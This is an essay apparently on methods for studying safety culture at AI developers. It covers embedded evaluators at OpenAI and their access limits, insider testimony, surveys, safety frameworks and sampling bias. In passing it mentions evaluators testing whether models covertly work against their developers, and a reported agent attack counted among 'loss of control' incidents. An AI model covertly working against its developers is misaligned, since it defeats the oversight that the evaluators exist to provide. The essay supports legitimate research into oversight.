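On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures, controls and norms around a model, such as how a company responds to concerning behaviour, as on the model itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

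OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from passages of OpenAI's post that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
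| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

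Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This information is probably the most promising part of the programme for a researcher interested in norms, because it concerns what people do with bad news shortly before a launch.

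### Who may speak, and who may quote them

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by NPR, adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which staff use to message each other.

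A longer visit doesn't make up for an approved list of interviewees that leaves out key witnesses. Suppose 100 people worked on a project, and five of them saw colleagues ignore a warning. An assessor who interviews 10 people at random has about a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five, and about an 84 percent chance if she interviews 30. If the approved list omits all five, the chance is zero however many people she interviews from it. A manager could omit them without any bad faith. He might list the senior engineers because they know the project best, when the five witnesses were junior staff on a night shift.

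An equally important rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to research on norms than to research on models. An assessor who hears that a model cheats on a test can run the test herself. But if an engineer says that her team would resent a delay, the assessor can't check this by running a test, and OpenAI may not be able to attest to what the engineer's colleagues privately think.

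The right to disclose refusals makes up for some of this. Suppose employees make 100 relevant statements, half of them unfavourable to the company, and none can be established independently. OpenAI attests to 45 of the favourable statements and 20 of the unfavourable ones. Readers who saw only the 65 published statements would think that 31 percent were unfavourable. If Apollo also reported the 35 refusals, without their content, readers could work out that the true share was between 20 and 55 percent. That range is wide, but it includes the correct figure of 50 percent. For this to work, Apollo would have to report the number of refusals, not just that some occurred.

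OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two planned reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, whose evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The terms give much less access than an employee has. An employee can read Slack, talk to a colleague at lunch without telling anyone, and stay longer than four months. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi shares that criticism but is glad that credible organisations will do useful work there. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord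 it signed in September and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in some limits. CNA notes that AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to their rivals. An assessor who visits several developers could do so without meaning to.

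That worry is a good reason to keep an assessor away from the design of an unreleased model, but a weaker reason to prevent a junior engineer from telling her in private that he was afraid to report a problem. The rule against private conversations may exist because OpenAI can't easily tell in advance which ones would reveal technical secrets, but the company could allow them and check the assessors' notes for secrets afterwards.

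EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) suggests that the arrangement has since had problems. It quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't say where or when Meinke made the complaint, so the complaint needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access is already proving useful.

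For studying safety culture, the scope of an assessment may matter more than the level of access. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo's team may come closest, because OpenAI has agreed to show it records of interventions in training and of behaviour that the monitors flagged. Those records could show when staff stepped in and how long they took, but probably not whether staff acted on an order, a rule or a norm, which Apollo has not set out to ask.

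Anthropic's programme is harder to assess. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* credited Anthropic with the idea but judged in mid-November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. This may be unfair, since Anthropic reached its agreement with METR in October, before OpenAI announced its programme. However, it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

Even before these pledges, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) credited one company, apparently Anthropic, with giving Greenblatt "employee-level access". The phrase is ambiguous, but the Institute listed it as an example of access to models. A researcher with that kind of access may run excellent experiments on a model without learning how the company's staff treat a colleague who asks for a delay.

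### California's suit as a source of records

Lawyers can obtain records that no researcher could get through negotiation. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The public learned from such testimony why Sutskever signed the 2023 staff letter.

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could produce much more material. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Both that figure and the suit's statement about OpenAI's culture are still only allegations. The list of incidents may be more useful to a researcher than the statement about culture, because if the records behind the list became public, she could compare how staff responded to 80 events at one company instead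 of relying on the most famous one.

The parties and the judge control which documents a lawsuit makes public. A judge can seal those that contain trade secrets, and a settlement can keep most of the others private. But some settlements have required disclosure. When American states settled their suits against the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies had to publish internal documents, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps millions of them in a public archive. California could ask for similar terms in a settlement with an AI developer, although AI developers would have a stronger argument than cigarette makers that their files contain dangerous or valuable secrets.

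Court records also leave out whatever neither side needs. The state's lawyers have to show that things went wrong, so they have little reason to request messages from weeks when staff halted a test and nothing happened. OpenAI's lawyers might introduce some of those messages, but they would choose the most flattering ones. The Challenger commission's records had a similar gap, which Vaughan had to fill herself. A researcher who uses the California records will need records of ordinary incidents from elsewhere, and OpenAI may be reluctant to supply them while the suit continues.

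### What a study should disclose about its access

Any study of an AI developer will depend on somebody's permission or on a lawsuit, so readers need to know the terms of access. AI safety researchers seem better at admitting limits than at letting others check their work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot review of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Navaie acknowledges that the study is very small, with ten papers and one coder, and the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie proposes a code of practice with four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can protect commercial secrets and dangerous information without hiding everything else.

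Most facts about access belong among the things a researcher can safely publish. She should disclose:

- every developer she approached, and whether it agreed, refused or did not answer;
- who chose the people she interviewed, and whom she asked to see but could not;
- any agreement she signed, who could remove text, and how often they did so;
- money, shares, job offers or legal disputes that connect her or her employer to the company;
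- which records she needed but did not see, and which of her conclusions might change if she saw them.

Mother Jones ends its critical article on the assessors with an example of the fourth item, a note that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. The assessors' interests matter too. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A reader would want to know this, though it doesn't show that Goodfire's findings will be biased. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include sections on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

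A company might object to some of these disclosures, but few could help a competitor build a model. The disclosures could also change how a reader interprets a result. For example, if a study reports that 12 of 15 engineers would halt a dangerous test, it matters a lot whether the researcher drew the 15 names from a staff list or a vice-president supplied them.

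## What testimony, surveys and documents can show

The invented developer D was a deviant case only because the researcher had scored its safety norms at 9 out of 10. If the true score was 4, her model would have predicted that D's staff escalate 42 percent of warnings, close to the actual figure of 40. Critical cases also depend on measurement, because a company can't be a hard test of strong norms unless its staff hold them. For real developers, a researcher has to estimate how strong the norms are from what insiders say, how staff answer questionnaires and what companies write about themselves.

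### Robinson's resignation essay

In his essay about leaving OpenAI, David Robinson describes what he saw, draws conclusions from it, and judges how much care is enough. These three kinds of claim often appear in the same paragraph, but a researcher has to check them in different ways.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee as writing that he "never encountered a colleague" with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. This observation is good evidence that such people were rare at OpenAI, but not that there were none. OpenAI had roughly 10,000 staff by July 2026. Suppose he knew 500 of them, more or less at random. If 100 of the 10,000 had such experience, the probability that he would have met none of them is below 1 percent. If only 10 did, it is about 60 percent.

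He also said that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes to staffing or culture. He knows this about the people he worked with, but he can't have seen how every team spent its time.

His main inference is that releasing systems and then improving the safeguards, a form of trial and error that OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a company can't learn from its errors without making some. The second is empirical, and the Hugging Face attack fits it, but incidents might also have become larger because OpenAI was running many more agents. A researcher would want to compare the harm per thousand hours of agent activity in 2025 and 2026.

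Tom's Hardware points out that aviation and nuclear power learned their lessons from disasters. Robinson's argument can still hold, because he thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. But his argument then depends on how likely such a loss is, and working at OpenAI isn't enough to settle that.

His central charge is a judgement. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was not achieving the level of care he believes is needed. Someone could accept his account of everything he saw and still think OpenAI is careful enough. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also saw in the culture an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. That is partly an observation and partly a judgement, and a researcher could make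 it more precise by asking how many days launch schedules left for dealing with unexpected test results.

OpenAI's reply mostly addresses the judgement. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told TechCrunch that the company was strengthening security where it tests models, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. None of this contradicts what Robinson says he saw. He could cite these measures as further examples of trial and error, since several followed the summer's failures. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and scrapped the release of a new one. Both sides can cite these events, so they are weak evidence for either. A costly precaution against a kind of failure that hadn't happened yet would be clearer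 evidence in OpenAI's favour.

Robinson's motives are also relevant. He disclosed in the essay that he had hired a PR firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Some readers proposed that anyone who leaves OpenAI or a similar company over conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This seems reasonable, though the disclosures would be hard to interpret. Someone who leaves rich can afford to criticise, but if he still owns shares he may lose money when people believe him. Robinson also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). This counts somewhat in his favour, because someone who only wanted revenge would probably have left it out.

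### When several accounts count as one

The articles cited above all rest on the same essay, and Bot Mutiny took its quotations from TechCrunch's report of it, so they count as one witness. Most readers would soon notice this with news articles, but a shared source is harder to notice when several insiders speak.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo said that resignations had sharply reduced the number of researchers at OpenAI who worked on preventing catastrophes from future AI systems. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left, after the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the main team. These ten departures are weaker evidence about the company than ten unrelated ones would be, because people who work on the same problem tend to share managers and budgets and to talk to each other about whether to leave. If OpenAI had treated one research programme badly, all ten might have left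 without knowing how the teams that handled launches behaved. Kokotajlo could also only guess why the others left.

Suppose a critical account from a former employee has a probability of 0.6 if the safety culture is weak and 0.3 if it is strong. Five independent accounts would raise the probability of a weak culture from 0.5 to 0.97. If all five people are repeating one grievance that spread through their team, the probability should rise only to 0.67, the same as for one account. Most real groups of witnesses are between these extremes. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff, so he had presumably read or heard what they said. But he wrote launch reports while they did research, so his account is somewhat independent of theirs.

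A researcher can judge how independent two witnesses are by asking whether they saw different events, reported to different managers, and recorded their views before hearing each other's. A message one of them sent on the day of the event is particularly useful, because later conversations can't have influenced it.

A journalist can reduce the problem by interviewing widely. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives. One team's grievance is unlikely to dominate so many interviews, though dozens of people can still repeat the same story about a well-known event. Checkable details are more useful than general impressions. For example, the article reports that before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it had learned of a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's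 protocols about which he had not been forthcoming. Checking for a dated approval could confirm or refute the breach.

Outside lawyers who reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal. But they produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so their conclusion is hard to compare with the interviews.

### People who leave and people who stay

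Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them think it rushes its launches. In one year, 20 percent of these critics leave, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. The company loses 60 critics and 35 others, so critics make up about 63 percent of the leavers, although they were 30 percent of the staff. The difference grows if critics are more likely to publish their reasons for leaving. If 30 of the 60 critics do so and only one of the 35 others does, about 97 percent of the public accounts will be critical.

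Interviewing only people who stayed produces the opposite error, because it undercounts critics. Critics now make up 240 of the 905 remaining staff, or about 27 percent. That is close to the original 30 percent, but if the same pattern of departures repeats every year and new hires resemble the people who stay, the share will keep falling. An annual survey would then show steady improvement even if the company never changed its launch practices. A researcher can detect this by following the same people from year to year, including those who leave.

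Some former employees defend OpenAI. An engineer who left in 2025 published a mostly favourable account and wrote that safety received more attention at the company than outsiders thought. Much of the work he described concerned practical harms such as abuse and self-harm, whereas the researchers who left in 2024 worried about losing control of future systems. He and the researchers may all have described OpenAI accurately but meant different things by "safety".

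### A survey before a blowout

A questionnaire can reach people who would never write an essay or speak to a journalist, but their answers might be a poor guide to what staff do. Antonsen tested this in *Assessing safety culture* on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well there and surfaced in the sea around the platform. It did not ignite and nobody died, but it could easily have destroyed the platform.

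Staff on Snorre Alpha completed a safety culture survey in 2003, before the blowout. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority and a second team each investigated the accident. Antonsen compared the survey results with the two investigations to see whether the results had shown any sign of the problems that investigators later found.

The survey presented a generally favourable picture of Snorre Alpha, but the investigators described serious weaknesses in how people on the platform planned and carried out dangerous work. The authority criticised failures to follow procedures, assess risks properly and involve managers enough. Someone who had read only the survey would probably have considered the platform a good example of a strong safety culture.

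The mismatch has several possible explanations:

- The culture may have deteriorated between the survey and the blowout. Statoil had taken over the platform from Norsk Hydro in 2003, and a new operator can unsettle established habits.
- Staff may have answered honestly about their attitudes, but their attitudes had little influence on how they planned work on a well.
- Staff may have thought of safety as avoiding falls and crushed fingers. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.
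- The investigators knew that something had gone badly wrong. They might have found similar faults on a platform that had no accident, if anyone had asked them to look.

The last explanation is serious because it means the survey could have been right and the investigations too harsh. Antonsen's comparison can't rule this out without a similar investigation of an uneventful platform. But the faults the authority listed included breaches of requirements for the barriers that keep gas in a well, and such breaches are less open to interpretation than remarks about attitudes.

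A helicopter squadron later provided a similar test by chance. Assessors rated its safety culture as very mature in how it balanced safety against the mission and how it dealt with rule-breaking. Shortly afterwards, a taxiing helicopter's rotor struck an obstacle, and independent investigators identified problems in both areas as causes of the accident.

These two cases refute the claim that a good survey result guarantees a strong safety culture, but they can't show how often surveys mislead. Both drew attention because an accident followed, and few people write about a good survey result followed by an ordinary year. If 80 percent of organisations with a strong culture and 60 percent of those with a weak one get a good result, then a good result would raise the probability of a strong culture from 0.5 to 0.57. To estimate the real percentages, a researcher would need surveys from dozens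 of sites, with and without accidents.

One problem may be that questionnaires measure only part of a culture. Glendon and Stanton's *Perspectives on Safety Culture* describes three levels. Behaviour, and perhaps the norms that go with it, is the easiest to observe. Attitudes and perceptions lie deeper, and researchers can ask about them or infer them from behaviour. Core values are the deepest, and understanding them probably requires ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people she studies. A safety climate survey measures the middle level, though it can also capture norms if it asks staff what they expect of their colleagues.

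### Surveying an AI developer

In December 2025, Anthropic published a survey of how 132 of its engineers and researchers used AI in their work. The survey did not directly measure safety norms, but its methods illustrate the problems a survey of those norms would face. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal channels. It also messaged 207 people from 20 teams, and 64 of them (31 percent) replied. The responses were not anonymous, and Anthropic warned that this might have made them more favourable.

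Suppose a survey of safety norms got the same response, with 64 of 207 people replying to a direct message, and 51 of the 64 said they would feel free to object to a launch. That is 80 percent of respondents, but the figure for all 207 could be anywhere from 25 percent, if all 143 nonrespondents disagreed, to 94 percent, if they all agreed. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, but people who are afraid to object to a launch may also be afraid to answer a question about it, and nobody can tell how many of the nonrespondents stayed silent for that reason.

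Removing names may not be enough to reassure staff, since "a woman on the night shift who joined in May" might be only one person. Randomised response is a technique that protects people better. Each respondent privately rolls a die before answering whether she has ever kept quiet about a dangerous launch. She answers yes if she rolls a one, no if she rolls a six, and truthfully otherwise. No individual answer reveals anything for certain, but if p is the true share who kept quiet, then

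P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6)p.

If 40 percent answer yes, p is 35 percent. But rolling a die adds noise. With 132 respondents, the margin of error is about 50 percent larger than it would be if everyone answered truthfully without a die. The method also doesn't help with people who ignore the survey, or who distrust it and answer no whatever they roll.

### What a safety framework measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

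For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the graders gave a score, quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. One developer's score of 75 percent for "strong risk culture" therefore reflects only what it wrote. The graders acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their scheme would give a low score to a company whose engineers routinely halt dangerous tests if its documents didn't mention the practice.

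The scores are more informative when the question is about the framework itself. The graders found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail.

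Both careful and careless companies may word their safety promises vaguely. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that takes its promises seriously might therefore make fewer precise ones, to avoid being fined over a technicality. A careless company might do the same because it doesn't intend to keep its promises. The law makes precise promises more credible, but it also makes it harder to tell why a promise is vague.

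Documents are most useful when a researcher can compare a promise with what the company later did. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was supposed to prevent AI from disempowering humanity. Tech Brew recounts a report in *The New Yorker* that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that is correct, the team received a tenth or less of what OpenAI promised. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" didn't match much traditional AI safety work, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects or at least "safety-adjacent" ones, but this doesn't explain the shortfall. Records of how the company allocated its processors could show how much the team received, but not whether managers broke the promise deliberately or kept postponing it.

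### The European signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories are also expected to promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code includes seven examples of what would indicate one. The table lists these examples in paraphrase, with the evidence a researcher would need for each.

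| Sign of a healthy risk culture | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | Staff's accounts of what leaders said and did |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks | Records of challenges and their results |
| Risk assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence | Pay rules, reporting lines, and the later careers of assessors who delayed a launch |
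| Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Questions, response rate and results |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Dates and outcomes of the reports |
| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the annual notices |
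| The company does not retaliate against staff who report these risks to the authorities | What happened to people who made such reports |

Of the Code's examples, only the whistleblower policy and its notices can be checked almost entirely from documents, so the Code is a much better guide to culture than a search for the words "risk culture" in a framework. But the examples are not requirements, and some are ambiguous. If staff at one company file 50 reports a year and staff at another file two, the first company may have more dangers, or its staff may trust it more. The share of reports that led to a change, and how quickly they did, would be easier to interpret than the total.

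The sign about retaliation concerns only reports to public authorities. It wouldn't clearly cover OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and Balesni, even if their account is entirely correct, because their dispute with the company was about contact with outside researchers. Given the Snorre Alpha case, a favourable staff survey should not count for much without evidence from elsewhere.

### Combining the sources

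Companies in other industries already combine these sources. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?* (Perry, 2016) describes how the risk-management firm DNV GL assessed itself with a company-wide survey, accident and incident data, interviews and a review of its management documents. But a researcher who uses several methods still has to decide what to conclude when the results conflict.

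A sensible rule is to use each source only for what the people behind it could observe, and to count sources with a common origin as one. Researchers should also have some evidence of both expectations and conduct before accepting that a norm exists.

A researcher might test the claim that staff at an invented developer feel free to object to a launch. The researcher starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.5 and estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be.

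| Evidence | If the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy invites objections | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| In an anonymous survey, 85% of respondents say they would feel free to object | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Three former members of one team say that managers resented objections | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Staff objected before 5 of the last 12 launches, and their careers did not suffer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

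After the policy, the survey and the testimony, the probability is about 0.47, so she has learned almost nothing about the claim. The launch records raise it to 0.82. This assumes that the three former colleagues are repeating one shared story. If she treated them as independent, the final probability would be only 0.53, so her conclusion depends heavily on whether they saw different things.

Before treating the five objections in the launch records as encouraging, the researcher should also find out how many people had doubts. If confidential interviews show that 40 people did and only five of them objected, seven in eight kept quiet. The five may have been senior engineers who could easily find other jobs. She should then reduce the likelihood ratio for the records, perhaps to 1 or less, and her confidence in the claim would fall back to about a half.

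She should also check whether conflicting sources refer to the same period. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI scrapped its new model in late September 2026 after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. This suggests that staff could influence a launch by objecting to it, but Constantin says only that the model failed the company's own safety tests, so the company may have been following a rule. Korbak, who was dismissed a few days later, said afterwards that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. Both accounts could be true if the dismissals changed what staff expected. Combining them would misdescribe both months, so an interviewer should ask the same engineers about September and October separately, and ask what they did the last time they had doubts.

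## Rare and unrepresentative cases

A researcher can measure safety norms perfectly in the cases she has and still be wrong about the rest. Most of the events that outsiders know about at AI developers are failures, and they came to light partly for that reason. They are also few and come from companies that watch and copy each other. Adding more cases of the same kind would enlarge the sample, but it would still overrepresent failures and the cases would still not be independent.

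### Studying only the failures

Suppose that AI developers make 1,000 risky decisions, 900 of them under commercial pressure, and that 1 percent of decisions go wrong with or without pressure. Pressure has no effect in this invented example. It is present in nine of the ten failures and in 891 of the 990 decisions that went well, which is 90 percent of each group. But someone who studied only the failures might conclude that pressure causes most of them, because they wouldn't see that it was just as common when decisions went well.

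Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed that respected scholars make it too. Many had studied a few fast-growing developing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers, so the scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 (free unions that strike fairly often) to 4 (for example, illegal unions or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

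Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Geddes thinks that sample is also misleading, because East Asia grew unusually fast, so choosing countries by region was nearly the same as choosing them by growth. A researcher who picks AI developers because they are often in the news may be doing something similar without realising it.

Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Skocpol had developed it from France, Russia and China. She used contrasting cases for other steps in her argument, but not for this one. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with roughly that structure and counted defeats in war that brought invasion or loss of territory. Of the eight defeats she found, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within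 20 years. Geddes didn't regard this as a definitive refutation, because she hadn't drawn the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude.

Epidemiologists deal with the problem by comparing people who have a disease with people who don't. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on 649 British men with lung cancer, all but two of whom smoked. That would have proved little by itself, because all but 27 of 649 comparable male patients without lung cancer smoked too. But the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times higher among the men with lung cancer. A researcher at an AI developer could likewise compare all ten failures with 40 uneventful decisions drawn at random. If she found commercial pressure in 90% of both groups, she would have no reason to blame it for the failures.

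### What Collier and Mahoney replied

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, think some methodologists go too far in concluding that researchers should avoid studies in which every case has the same outcome. Such studies can help rule out some explanations, and they are a good way to find new ones. When researchers know little about an outcome, looking closely at one or two occurrences may be more useful than making a broad comparison before they know what to measure. Collier and Mahoney still recommend adding some contrasting cases, even if the researcher studies them less closely. Geddes had also accepted studies of a single outcome as a way to generate theories, but not to test them.

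Collier and Mahoney also distinguish this problem from a less obvious one, which arises when a researcher compares more and less extreme cases within a group that all score high on the outcome. In their hypothetical example, regional governments' performance improves by 0.77 points for each extra point of civic spirit. Among governments that score at least 120 out of 200 for performance, the figure drops to 0.18. A government with little civic spirit gets into this group only if something else made it perform well, so civic spirit seems to matter less than it does.

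A list of the worst accidents at AI developers would be a biased sample for testing whether safety norms matter. A company with strong norms would appear on it only if something else had gone badly wrong, such as an outage on the night of a dangerous test. The listed companies with strong norms might therefore have had accidents about as bad as those with weak norms, and a researcher comparing them could underestimate the importance of norms and overestimate that of outages. Collier and Mahoney argue that studying each case in more detail can't remove this bias. A detailed study might correctly explain every accident on the list and still be a poor guide to what usually keeps a company safe.

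A narrow comparison can be justified when large and small accidents have different causes. If large accidents happen because many AI agents act together, and small ones because an engineer mistypes a command, combining them may obscure the causes of each. But a researcher who studies only large accidents for this reason shouldn't generalise her findings to small ones.

Near misses help researchers study what causes problems separately from what helps staff catch them. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 decisions begin to go wrong and staff catch 40 of them in time. Comparing the 40 near misses with the ten failures could show what helps staff catch a problem, and comparing all 50 with uneventful decisions could show what starts one. Commercial pressure might leave staff less time to notice problems without making problems more common. A study that combined near misses with uneventful decisions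 could easily overlook this.

### Failures are easier to see

Suppose that norms fail in 10 percent of 1,000 decisions, and that outsiders learn of 40 percent of the failures but only 2 percent of the successes. They will hear about 40 failures and 18 successes, so about 69 percent of the cases they know of will be failures. Someone who took these cases as typical would overestimate the failure rate almost sevenfold.

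If the researcher knew what share of each kind of case outsiders learn about, she could correct for the difference. Dividing 40 by 0.4 and 18 by 0.02 gives the original 100 failures and 900 successes. But nobody knows these rates for AI developers, and the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the smaller one. From the same 58 known cases, she would estimate a failure rate of about 5 percent if she believed that outsiders learn of 1 percent of successes, and about 18 percent if she believed they learn of 4 percent.

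Differences in how often failures become public can also reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose two developers each make 1,000 decisions. One fails in 10 percent of them, and 60 percent of its failures become public. The other fails in 20 percent, and 20 percent of its failures become public. The public will hear of 60 failures at the safer company and 40 at the more dangerous one. A developer that publishes detailed incident reports may therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing.

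Adding uneventful cases doesn't correct the bias that arises when some failures are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that half of all decisions are made under commercial pressure and that pressure has no effect on safety, but that journalists learn of about 60 percent of failures with pressure and 30 percent of those without it, perhaps because angry former employees are more likely to tell them about the first kind. Two-thirds of the public failures will then involve pressure, compared with half of the uneventful decisions, and a researcher comparing the two groups will find a link between pressure and failure that doesn't exist.

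The best remedy is to choose cases from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The public hears about all of a company's launches, whether or not anything goes wrong, but a list of them would omit the launches that staff prevented, which are the most important successes for someone who studies safety norms. For example, it would not include OpenAI's scrapped model of September 2026. A list of every model that entered pre-launch testing would be better, as would a log of every alert from a monitoring system, but outsiders can seldom get either.

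### What 20 clean decisions show

Suppose a researcher draws 20 decisions at random from a developer's records and finds that staff followed the safety norm in all of them. If the true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest failure rate that she can't rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

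Twenty decisions without a failure are compatible with a norm that fails up to about one time in seven. Dividing 3 by the number of decisions approximates this limit, and gives 15 percent here. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 decisions without a failure.

The formula assumes that the developer makes far more than 20 decisions. If it made only 40 that year and she checked 20 of them, she could rule out five or more failures among the 40 but not four, so the limit would be 10 percent. The formula also assumes she drew the decisions herself. If a manager picked 20 that he was proud of, she would learn almost nothing about the others.

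Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. Even if every flight had carried the same independent risk, that record would have been compatible with a loss rate as high as 12 percent. Richard Feynman found that risk estimates at NASA ranged from about 1 in 100, typical of working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The 24 flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. Someone who thought both equally likely before the first flight should have raised the probability of management's figure from 0.5 to only about 0.56. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights.

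A researcher with few events to study may be able to learn more from each one. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when they have little experience to draw on, as when an airline has hardly any fatal accidents. One strategy is to record more details of each event and have people with different interests interpret it. Another is to imagine histories that didn't happen, including ones that nearly did. This lets people try to learn from an event that has never occurred, which is a "sample of fewer than one".

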